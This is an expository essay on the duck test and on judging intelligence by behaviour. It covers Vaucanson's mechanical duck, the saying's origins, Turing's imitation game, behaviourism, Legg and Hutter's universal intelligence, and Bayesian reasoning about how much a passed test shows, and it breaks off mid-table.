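# Duck tests: judging intelligence by behaviour, and the gap between what a test measures and what it is taken to measure

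## What a duck test is

A duck test is an inference from what a thing observably does to what it is, or to an ability it has. The name comes from a saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it is probably a duck. People reason about minds in the same way. When someone explains a joke, follows a complicated instruction and spots the mistake in a contract, people presume that person understands the language, without examining their brain. Computer programs now do such things too. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the same inference is justified for programs, and about what a good score on a test of understanding shows about a program.

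Spelled out, the inference runs:

1. This thing looks, swims and quacks in a certain way.
2. Ducks usually do that, and things that are not ducks seldom do.
3. So this thing is probably a duck.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of the second premise, which is easy to forget. Quacking helps identify a duck only if other things mostly don't quack. But in 1933 a West Virginia wildlife magazine pointed out that the frog quacks, swims and dives like a duck, has webbed feet and lives along the water. *The Duck Test* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the passage from another member's post.

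Suppose that 95 of every 100 ducks on a marsh quack, and that 5 of every 100 frogs make a noise that passes for a quack. If the marsh has 100 ducks and 100 frogs, 95 of the 100 animals that quack are ducks. If it has 100 ducks and 10,000 frogs, 95 ducks and 500 frogs quack, so a quack is about five times as likely to come from a frog as from a duck, even though ducks quack as often as before. Checking for webbed feet as well would hardly help, because frogs have them too, but checking for feathers would distinguish the ducks from the frogs.

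This is why the saying needs its "probably". Wikipedia's article on the duck test has at different times classed it as induction (generalising from past cases) and as abduction (choosing the explanation that best fits the observations). In both, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Without the "probably", the saying becomes either an overconfident inference or a definition by which anything that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is a duck.

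### Vaucanson's duck

The French automaton maker Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck in 1738. It could quack, rear up on its legs, bow its neck, flap its wings, drink and eat, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Robot Birds*, and it became famous because it could also excrete. *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life*, by the historian Jessica Riskin (2003), describes a machine that swallowed corn and grain and, "after a pregnant pause", produced a convincing dropping.

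In a 1742 booklet, quoted in Weird Historian's *The Greatest Robot of the 1700s was a Pooping Duck*, Vaucanson wrote that he had represented the workings of the intestines, and that his mechanical duck took corn from a spectator's hand, swallowed it and digested it. Spectators had decent grounds for believing him. The duck swallowed corn and, after an interval, expelled something that looked and smelled like droppings. Everything else they had seen do this was an animal that digested its food. They could reason this way without mistaking the machine for a living duck, because they were judging only whether it could digest, not what kind of thing it was.

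The conclusion was false. A Stanford University article on Riskin's research recounts that in 1783 a careful observer worked out that the duck was partly a fraud. The corn went no further than a container at the base of the throat. Before each performance, somebody loaded a second container, at the rear, with artificial excrement, which the duck ejected shortly after eating.

The spectators' second premise was sound until Vaucanson built his duck, because before then practically nothing swallowed and excreted without digesting. Spectators could have run better tests even without seeing inside the duck. If they had fed it dyed corn, its droppings would have been undyed, and a second and third helping in quick succession would presumably have emptied the rear container.

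The fraud was confined to the duck's digestion. Vaucanson boasted that anatomists would find no fault in the construction of the wings, and the article calls the duck an impressive simulation of a live duck's behaviour in other respects. Exposing the fraud did not make the wings any less good, nor did it show that machines cannot digest. Riskin describes people in the duck's century as torn between the idea that life is fundamentally mechanical and the suspicion that technology could never reproduce parts of it. Anyone who held the second view could have taken the hidden container as support for it, but they would have been wrong about digestion at least. More than two centuries later, the Belgian artist Wim Delvoye exhibited *Cloaca*, which takes in food and puts out something like excrement, as the duck did, but which, according to the American Physical Society, really does break the food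 down into waste.

### Where the saying comes from

People have taken the machine for the origin of the saying because it fits so well. In 2022, Wikipedia's article *Duck test* put Vaucanson under "History", citing only a 2015 piece in the *Mirror*, a British newspaper. Sean Trott's essay on AI, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, repeats the story in a footnote and cites Wikipedia. This is weak evidence, and the printed record of the saying starts some two hundred years after the duck, in an American quarrel that had nothing to do with automata. Neither Wikipedia nor Trott gives any evidence linking the two.

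The phrase is more often attributed to the Indiana poet James Whitcomb Riley, who died in 1916 and supposedly wrote that he calls a bird a duck when it walks, swims and quacks like one. Wikipedia cited a 2007 guidebook to Indiana's highways for this. Popik, in *If it looks like a duck, walks like a duck*, a collection of dated early uses, says the phrase appears nowhere in Riley's work. John Baker, who raised the question on the Dialect Society's list, could not find it either, though he had searched only part of the poetry.

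The earliest use in Popik's collection is from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* of 29 September 1946. Emil Mazey, an official of the United Auto Workers, objected at a labor meeting to a resolution he considered Communist. The man who had proposed it challenged Mazey to prove him a Communist. Mazey said that he couldn't, but that when he saw a bird that quacked and walked like a duck, had feathers and webbed feet and associated with ducks, "I'm certainly going to assume that he IS a duck." According to the *Sentinel*, "Quack! Quack!" then became a rallying cry for anti-Communists in Detroit's union halls. Mazey may not have used these exact words, since a Toronto paper printed a rather different version two weeks later.

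Baker asked whether anyone could find an older example. In reply, Taylor-Blake (2024), in *The Duck Test*, found a 1918 joke in which the thing that has feathers and quacks like a duck is a duck. O'Toole found a child's riddle from 1919 about a four-legged, furry animal that quacks. The answer is a dog, and the child explains that the quack was there to make the riddle harder. Neither is a duck test, although the second shows how such a test can mislead. According to a discussion at *If it looks like a duck*, other people credit Mazey's union president, Walter Reuther, or Senator Joseph McCarthy. So 1946 is best taken as the earliest documented date, and Mazey as the first known user but not necessarily the inventor.

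Early versions of the test differed in how confidently they drew the conclusion. Mazey said he would "assume" the bird was a duck. Reuther, in a version that Quotewise attributes to him, said only that "the possibility is that he is a duck". James Carey, another union leader, dropped the hedge in 1948. *Time* reported that when he was asked whether he believed certain rival officials were members of the Communist Party, he answered, "I don't think that makes any difference", and added that someone who walks, swims and quacks like a duck is a duck. Mazey was guessing at a hidden fact, party membership, from outward signs, and could have been wrong. Carey's conclusion no longer depended on whether the officials were party members, so a membership list could not have refuted it.

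Baker wrote that the duck test is "quintessentially unreliable" as a guide to ornithology, but that lawyers think well of it as a practical way to decide how the law should treat something. A tax authority may need to know only how an organisation behaves, but whether the thing in a pond will lay eggs depends on whether it is actually a duck.

### Trott's two views of language models

Trott's essay applies the saying to language models. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Trott explains that it assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so a model of English should rate "salt and pepper" as more likely than "salt and computer". He was writing after Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that the company's dialogue model LaMDA was sentient. His examples, LaMDA and GPT-3, are now several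 generations old, but people still hold the positions he describes.

He first sets sentience aside. Whether there is anything it is like to be a machine is a question about consciousness, which may or may not be connected with understanding, and people can study understanding without answering it. He compares understanding to parsing, or sorting a sentence into its grammatical parts, which most people are willing to treat as a mechanical operation that needs no inner experience. The same separation applies to intelligence more broadly, since whether a system can reason through a new problem is a different question from whether it feels anything while doing so.

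Trott finds that most people's views on whether language models understand fall into two camps. One, which he calls axiomatic rejection, holds that language models lack some necessary condition of understanding, such as a connection between words and the world, and therefore do not understand, however they behave. The other is the duck test view, which bases the answer on behaviour. His wording of this view shifts in a familiar way. He first says that models that behave as if they understand do understand, and a few paragraphs later that they "probably" do.

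Both views run into difficulties. Suppose a model matches people on a test of reading comprehension. Someone who holds that models cannot understand has to conclude that the test is a bad one, and may then have to stop using it on people as well. The duck tester's difficulty is that models keep passing tests. Trott reports that GPT-3 was getting closer to human performance on the False Belief Task, which requires keeping track of what another person wrongly believes. Psychologists treat the task as a hallmark test of "theory of mind", the capacity to attribute thoughts to others. The duck tester has to decide whether GPT-3 then has beliefs about other people's beliefs, whether five tests would be enough if one isn't, and whether the bar is the average person or something higher. Trott suspects that many answers to these questions will feel arbitrary.

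He ultimately sides with the duck testers ("more of a duck tester at heart") because he thinks evidence should be able to refute scientific claims about understanding. But he adds that theories of what understanding requires should guide the choice of tests. He also thinks understanding may not be all-or-nothing, so many different tests are needed because a model could have some aspects of it and lack others. He grants that some conditions for understanding might be facts about how a system is built that behaviour would never reveal. He asks whoever proposes such a condition to spell out what would satisfy it, since otherwise sceptics can keep changing what they require.

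Some positions fall between the camps. Someone might think that understanding a story requires a mental model of the situation it describes, but also that a language model could develop one and that experiments could show whether it has. This person believes in a necessary condition for understanding but is not an axiomatic rejecter, because they would use evidence to decide whether a language model meets it.

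The argument continued after GPT-3. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, described it as heated and surveyed the case for each side. Christopher Summerfield's book *These Strange New Minds* applied a version of the duck saying to AI, and in 2025 a correspondent objected to it in a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, reprinted in Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck*. The correspondent wrote that a thing that quacks "could be anything at all", such as a child's doll. This is right about quacking alone, but Summerfield's version also requires swimming and says "probably", so a few quacking dolls do not refute it. It would fail if things that are not ducks often both swam and quacked.

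### What a test stands in for

In practice, most people judge language models by benchmarks rather than by general impression. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. Trott counts benchmarks as a kind of duck test. Some of the terms used to discuss them come from psychology, and a driving test can illustrate what they mean.

The ability to drive is a construct, an ability or trait that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from performance. A driving examiner sees only one drive, in which a particular route, set of manoeuvres and marking sheet stand in for driving in general. Choosing a concrete task and scoring rule to represent a construct in this way is called operationalisation. A learner who has practised only on the streets around the test centre may pass and then drive dangerously on the motorway, while a good driver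 may fail from nerves.

Trott's most serious reservation about his own side is that such a gap can always open between what a test measures and what people think it measures. The gap can distort comparisons between scores as well as verdicts about ability. In March 2025, Trott argued in another post, *An overlooked problem with LLM benchmarks*, that a proxy for an ability may not map linearly onto the ability. A learner who makes ten faults on one driving test and five on the next has improved, but is not necessarily twice as good a driver. Similarly, a model whose benchmark score doubles is not necessarily twice as capable.

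Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that machine-learning researchers increasingly credit language models with reasoning or theory of mind because of benchmark results. He treats this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Anyone who credits a model with an ability in this way also assumes that systems without the ability seldom score so well, and a high score does not show that this is true.

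## Behaviour as the definition of intelligence and behaviour as evidence for it

Emil Mazey and James Carey both applied the duck test to suspected Communists, but only Mazey allowed that the conclusion could be false. People who apply the test to intelligence differ in the same way. The criterial reading is that being intelligent is nothing more than behaving intelligently, while the evidential reading is that intelligent behaviour is evidence of intelligence but can mislead.

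Suppose an ideal test of reasoning put a system through every situation in which reasoning could make a difference. On the criterial reading, a system that passed would be able to reason, because the ability consists in behaving as the test requires. On the evidential reading, it might still lack the ability, however unlikely that was. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, distinguishes false positives, in which an unintelligent system is judged intelligent, from false negatives, in which an intelligent system is judged unintelligent. On the criterial reading, the ideal test could produce neither error, but ordinary tests still could, because they cover only a few of the situations.

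### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

People often cite the mathematician Alan Turing as holding the criterial reading, although his text gives it rather weak support. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph set it aside in favour of a question about a game. He wrote that anyone who took the meaning of "think" from common usage would end up settling the matter by opinion poll, which he called absurd.

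The game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator in another room, who exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends the usual interpretation, in which the machine has to pass for a human being of either sex.

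Typing keeps voices and looks out of the game, and the interrogator may ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. An instant, correct answer would have given a machine away. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. He was too optimistic about the date, though language models have since done well in versions of the game.

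Many readers have taken the game for a definition. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, credits Turing with an "operational definition of thinking", meaning a definition that is a procedure for checking whether something thinks. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes French's earlier summary of Turing's claim, "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent", and rejects this interpretation. The summary makes the same inference as the duck test but leaves out the "probably". Turing's paper gives French's reading some support. Turing wrote that his questions about the game "replace our original", and he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He would have had little reason to call it meaningless if he had considered thinking a hidden fact and the game only a guide to it.

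Other passages are hard to read as a definition. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, points out that Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and that in 1952 Turing said he was not trying to define it. (A criterion here is a mark to judge by, so the word does not commit Turing to what this report calls the criterial reading.) Copeland's best argument rests on an objection that Turing himself raised, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that the interrogator would spot it at once. Turing thought this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. He therefore accepted that a thinking machine could fail the game, so success in the game cannot be a definition of thinking, which would have to cover everything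 that thinks.

This leaves open a weaker version of the criterial reading, on which passing is enough for thinking, because of what "thinking" means, but not required for it. Copeland answers that Turing commits himself in the text only to the claim that, in the actual world, whatever plays the game well thinks. An imaginary machine that played from an impossibly large table of stored answers would be a counterexample to the claim about meaning, but not to the claim about the actual world. Turing also wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon" the original question, because people would disagree about whether the substitute was appropriate. If he had defined thinking as success in the game, there would have been no separate original question to keep.

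Another interpretation makes intelligence depend on the judge's reaction. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, describe the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's proposal that Turing thought of intelligence roughly as some philosophers think of colour. On a simple theory of that kind, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Likewise, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. Proudfoot starts from Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. That remark is only about what people *regard* as intelligent, and they could be wrong. But if Proudfoot has Turing right, interrogators who credit a machine with intelligence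 under the proper conditions cannot be mistaken. This is much like the criterial reading, except that the interrogators' reaction, rather than the machine's behaviour, determines whether the machine is intelligent.

### Moor's case for treating the game as evidence

Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, gave the evidential reading its standard defence. He argued that the game is a good way to gather inductive evidence about whether a machine thinks, and that its value does not depend on its defining anything. On this inductive view, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, a machine's success gives people reason to believe that it can imitate whatever in a person's brain matters for thinking. Some versions make the stronger claim that it can reproduce those features and not merely imitate them. Laid out as a duck test, the reasoning goes like this:

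1. This machine holds up its end of a conversation, again and again, with people who may ask it anything and are trying to catch it out.
2. Thinking produces conversation of this kind in people, and hardly anything else produces it.
3. So this machine probably thinks.

Later discoveries can overturn a conclusion drawn from behavioural evidence. If an engineer opened the machine's cabinet and found a person inside typing the replies, observers would withdraw their verdict that the machine was thinking. They would have to admit that good evidence had misled them, but not that they had misunderstood the word "thinking".

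The strength of the evidence depends on how the game is played. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and of the human player, and the number of separate sessions, and notes that Turing never said how much confidence a given level of success should produce. Suppose interrogators correctly pick out a certain program nine times in ten. It will fool one interrogator in ten by luck, but three in a row only once in a thousand attempts, so a few more sessions can make luck an unlikely explanation. More sessions would not expose a program that wins reliably by some means other than thinking, because it would win those too. To detect that, the interrogator needs a different kind of question, one that such a program would be unlikely to answer well without thinking.

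Sugawara and Tsugita apply Moor's view to tests of language understanding. They propose that a score should raise or lower an observer's confidence that a system understands language under stated conditions, such as a particular task and kind of text. Anyone using the test has to decide which conditions matter and how confident they need to be.

### Defining the mind by what it does

Logical behaviourists, whose influence peaked in the middle of the twentieth century, held that statements about minds are statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when a stone hits it. For a logical behaviourist, to say that a girl understands long division is to say that she would get certain sums right, notice certain mistakes, and do many other things of this kind. The view is attractive because it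 explains how children can learn a word like "clever" when nobody can point to what is in a person's mind, and how people can know that anyone else has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a precise form of the view, on which justified claims about a thing's mental state rest on facts about its observable behaviour that by themselves entail that it has that state. The entry uses "criterial" for a weaker claim, on which the behaviour entails the mental state only in combination with other facts.

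Operationalism came from physics. Percy Bridgman, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), held that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations by which people apply it, so that "length" means what someone does with a measuring rod. He was reacting to Einstein, who had shown that physicists had for generations discussed whether distant events were simultaneous without having a procedure for finding out. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already defined intelligence in a similar way in 1923, when he wrote that it is what the tests test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, find this less facetious than it looks, because if intelligence is a general ability that affects many tasks, perhaps the most concrete description of it is the ability to do the sort of abstract problems found in intelligence tests. Boring offered the definition as a starting point, until further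 observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin's phrase "superficial view" suits these positions, since on all of them the facts that matter are about what a system does rather than its internal machinery.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, turned this idea into mathematics. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a rat or a program. The formula is

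$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

and its symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history of events.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and with a number called the reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
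- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

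Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A small example shows how the formula works. The agents can only press "up" or "down", and there are two environments. Press Up, adapted from an example in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), gives a reward of 0.1 for each press of "up". Alternate, adapted from the later paper, gives 0.1 for each press that differs from the one before. The first press is not rewarded and the next ten count, so the total reward in either environment is at most 1. If Press Up takes 2 bits to specify and Alternate takes 4, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Real programs would be far longer. The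 last column of the table swaps the two lengths.

| Agent | Reward in Press Up | Reward in Alternate | Υ with lengths 2 and 4 | Υ with lengths 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses "up" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Always alternates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Experiments, then adapts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.256 |

The adaptable agent wastes a press or two finding out what is rewarded, so a specialist beats it in each environment. With the original lengths it still comes first overall, with 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.275. Legg and Hutter similarly give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low universal intelligence because it could only play chess. A different reference machine can swap the lengths, and the alternating agent then comes first, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence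 on the machine in 2007, expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, and reported that nobody had found an elegant solution. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike concluded that it makes the measure entirely subjective.

The formula does not refer to what is inside the agent, so two agents that would earn the same rewards in every environment have the same universal intelligence, however they work. Legg and Hutter do not care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers. If understanding never made a measurable difference to performance, they would consider it of no practical concern.

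They also insist that their definition is not a test. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly or run an agent through infinitely many environments, so a tester would have to approximate $K$ and use a sample of environments. They compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of checks, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. They likewise expect actual tests of intelligence to have flaws, even though they define intelligence by behaviour.

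A single success counts for little on their account. In one of their examples, a questioner points to \$10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?", and the player wins each note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots him. A dim player who had not spotted the pattern might say "no" and live, even though "yes" was the more intelligent answer.

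### If the concept is the test

Boring's slogan is the easiest of these definitions to attack, at least if it is more than a starting point. The objection takes operationalism at its word:

1. A concept is nothing more than the procedure that people use to measure it.
2. Two different intelligence tests are two different procedures.
3. So the two tests define two concepts, and there is no one intelligence that both of them measure.
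4. A test goes wrong when its result differs from the truth about the thing it measures.
5. Under the first premise, the result of a properly conducted test *is* the truth about the thing it measures.
6. So no properly conducted test can be wrong.

Psychologists do not act as if they believe either conclusion. Legg and Hutter recount that Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and that David Wechsler later complained that Binet's tests relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put deaf people and people tested in a second language at a disadvantage. Wechsler meant that the tests underestimated these people's intelligence. A strict operationalist has to say instead that Wechsler only introduced another concept, and that a deaf child's low score on Binet's test accurately measured intelligence as that test defines it.

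Bridgman accepted the third step, holding that length measured with rods and length measured with light were strictly two concepts, which could share a name because the numbers agree where both methods apply. An operationalist about intelligence can likewise point out that people who do well on one test mostly do well on others. That is a reasonable ground for using one word, but it doesn't help when the tests disagree. Legg and Hutter describe a machine with separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which might get a respectable IQ but be next to useless at anything else. Anyone who calls that IQ misleading must think intelligence is more than what the test measures.

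Universal intelligence mostly escapes the objection, because it covers all computable environments rather than a particular set of questions. But the objection still applies to the choice of reference machine, because each machine yields a slightly different measure and the formula alone does not determine which of them measures intelligence.

### The super-Spartans

Hilary Putnam's best-known objection to logical behaviourism concerns pain. In *Brains and Behavior*, a paper from the early 1960s, he imagined a community of "super-Spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but whose values forbid them to show it. The adults have trained themselves never to wince or scream, and if they mention a pain at all, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. He then imagined "super-super-Spartans", who will not even admit that they know what pain is. The argument runs:

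1. If logical behaviourism is true, "she is in pain" means that she behaves, or is disposed to behave, in certain ways.
2. In that case nobody could coherently describe a person who is in pain and has no such disposition, any more than a married bachelor.
3. The story of the super-super-Spartans coherently describes such people.
4. So logical behaviourism is false.

A behaviourist will probably attack the third premise by arguing that these people are still disposed to scream, since they would scream if they stopped caring about their code. But this explains pain by what people would do if they had different values, and having values is a matter of having a mind. The behaviourist had promised to explain talk about minds in terms of behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if extra facts can be added to behaviour, "it has a mind" can be one of them, and then any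 behaviour, together with those facts, entails that the thing has a mind.

Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors rely on the symptoms a disease normally causes, but a patient can have the disease without them. In the same way, behaviour is evidence of pain but doesn't define it. Putnam's imagined Spartans, who feel pain but don't show it, are false negatives. People who doubt machine intelligence worry mostly about false positives, such as Ned Block's imagined machine that answers from a lookup table.

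### Intelligence as something one does

A behaviourist can accept Putnam's point about pain and still define intelligence by behaviour. Pain is a feeling, separate from what people do about it, but reasoning may be an activity, like dancing. If a woman moves in time with the music, keeps step with her partner and adjusts when the band speeds up, it would be strange to ask whether she is also dancing on the inside. Likewise, perhaps someone who reliably gets from the evidence to the right conclusion, on all sorts of subjects, is reasoning, and there is no further question about whether they really are.

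The obvious objection is that there could be intellectual Spartans, brilliant people who never show it. But they seem to be brilliant because they would solve hard problems if they tried, just as a dancer who is sitting down can still dance, so this example is much less damaging than Putnam's. It still does some damage, because "if they tried" brings back a word about minds. Legg and Hutter avoid the word by counting only the rewards that an agent actually goes after, so a genius indifferent to the rewards would score no better than a fool. They allow that an agent without goals might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

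Dancing, too, is more than movement. Suppose an experimenter makes a man's legs waltz by applying electric shocks to the muscles. Most people would deny that the man is dancing. The behaviourist can answer that he would stumble as soon as the music changed, unless the experimenter adjusted the shocks, in which case the skill would be the experimenter's. This is a fair answer, and it relies on what would happen in other circumstances, beyond the waltz that everyone saw.

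The dancing reply works best against the objection that a machine cannot be intelligent because it feels nothing, since dancing does not require any particular feeling either. It gives much less support for inferring an ability from a test score. An audience can see a dance, but the ability to dance includes dancing to music that the band has not played yet. A man who has learned one waltz by heart really does dance it, but people who have watched only that waltz do not know whether he could dance a tango.

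## The case for judging intelligence by behaviour

An examiner who is unsure whether someone understands a subject can ask further questions. Turing pointed out that his game, without the second player, was already in use as the oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator asks a poet whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet answers that it wouldn't scan, a reply that someone who had only memorised the poem would be unlikely to have ready.

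Behaviour is the only everyday way people have to judge minds. Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that nobody decides whether a person is intelligent by checking how their neurons fire. People judged each other's intelligence with fair success long before anyone knew what a neuron was. So anyone who trusts behaviour as evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines needs a reason for the difference.

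Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can understand things, and other people have brains of the same kind. This makes it likely, even before a student has said a word about poetry, that she can understand it. Having a human brain also limits the ways she could have produced a good answer. So judging people and machines by the same method doesn't mean drawing equally confident conclusions from the same answers.

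Asking a system why it did something has limits too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew this was the actual explanation and not just more plausible text. Rapaport adds that people's explanations of their own behaviour may be no better. ChatGPT's answer shows that it could produce a relevant reason, but not that this reason influenced its original choice of pronoun.

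A second advantage is that claims about behaviour can be shown to be wrong. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, put that question to readers. The first reply said this had been true for more than two years, and the second said "No, of course not." When the host asked for arguments, one commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asks models to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They draw the possum well, but the labels point more or less at random, so "ear" may point to a foot. The commenter thought this happened because models work from text and have no experience of animals. Another suspected an engineering problem, since developers had added vision to existing language models, and expected models to pass in one to three years. Anyone can check that prediction by giving models the same task. If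 a model with no experience of animals labels the possum correctly, the commenter who blamed lack of experience will need a different explanation or a different test.

Behavioural tests also leave open what a thinking thing is made of. Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique in his machines, and Rapaport accepts hand-written rules, neural networks or a mixture. This is an advantage over a rule that only brains can think, which would exclude machines without testing them. But a test that is neutral about mechanism can still favour a certain way of responding, as a typed examination in English would fail to show what a brilliant person who speaks only Hungarian knows.

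### Duck typing

The behavioural approach is strongest when a decision depends only on what a system will do. Duck typing in programming is an example. In a language such as Python, code often uses the operations it needs without checking what kind of object it has received, so any object that supports those operations will work. For instance, code that counts the words in a file by reading one line at a time will also work on text held in memory, as long as that text can be read line by line too. Nobody needs to ask whether the text is "really" a file, because the word count would be the same either way.

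This can still go wrong, because Python checks that an operation with the right name exists, not that it does what the programmer intended. If a shop's software has one "close" operation for files and another for branches, code that tidies up by closing everything could close a branch by mistake. An object that suits one use may also not suit another. If someone rewrites the word counter to report where on the disk the file is stored, it will no longer work with text in memory, which has no location on disk.

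Rapaport takes a similar view of AI, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest, in which the winner depends on the judges' tastes and there is no independent standard. People who accept the AI summary at the top of a page of Google results are treating it as they would a knowledgeable person's answer, even if they have never wondered whether it thinks. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, the summary combined him with another man of the same name, an associate professor of science and technology policy at George Washington University. A reader who believed it would have been misled whether or not the system was intelligent.

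The example supports Rapaport's point about harm, but people who rely on a system still need to know whether its next answer will be right, and treating the system as intelligent doesn't make it reliable. Rapaport agrees, and urges judges to err on the side of incredulity. He also lists eighteen things he thinks human-like intelligence involves, such as planning, remembering and caring about truth, and says that current models lack many of them. A judge who uses the list is relying on a view of what intelligence really is, so Rapaport can't set that question aside entirely.

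Many practical decisions depend only on how a system will behave. A travel agency that uses a translation program cares only about the translations, but these include next month's letters, which nobody has tested. Why the program did well on last month's letters therefore matters, because it affects whether the program will continue to do well. A few decisions depend on more than future behaviour, such as deciding whether switching a system off would wrong it.

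### How far a passed test should move the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the evidential reading an exact form:

$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(\text{not } A \mid B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Here $A$ means that the system has the ability, and $B$ means that it behaves in a certain way, such as passing a test. $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that a system with the ability passes. The odds that a system has the ability after it passes (the posterior odds) are the odds before the test (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a pass is with the ability than without it.

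Suppose the prior odds that a system has the ability are 1 to 9, a system with the ability passes with probability 0.9, and one without it passes with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the ability and 90 of those pass, while 900 lack it and 45 of those pass. So 90 of the 135 systems that pass have the ability, which gives the same odds of 2 to 1.

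Raising the pass rate among systems that have the ability would barely improve the odds that a passing system has it. If all 100 of them passed, the odds would rise only from 2 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. Halving the false passes, from 45 to about 22, would double the odds to 4 to 1. Failing is also informative. Only 10 systems with the ability fail, compared with 855 without it, so the odds that a failing system has the ability are about 1 to 86.

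Two views discussed earlier are extreme cases of the formula. Axiomatic rejection amounts to prior odds of zero, so the posterior odds are zero whatever the likelihood ratio. On the criterial reading, $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ is zero for an ideal test, so a pass establishes $A$.

Several tests should be better than one, but they add less when the same cause can explain passing all of them. Christopher Summerfield's version of the duck saying, for instance, requires swimming as well as quacking. A bath toy that floats is also quite likely to squeak, because its maker wanted it to resemble a duck, and selection for resemblance makes false passes more common. Floating and squeaking together are therefore weaker evidence than two unrelated signs would be.

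Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose there are five tests, and 90 per cent of systems with the ability pass each one, compared with 30 per cent of those without it. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the errors are independent, five passes have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 27 to 1. Independence here means that passing one test makes a system no more likely to pass the others, both among systems with the ability and among those without it. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 systems with and without independence.

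| How the errors are related | With the ability, pass all five | Without it, pass all five | Odds after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
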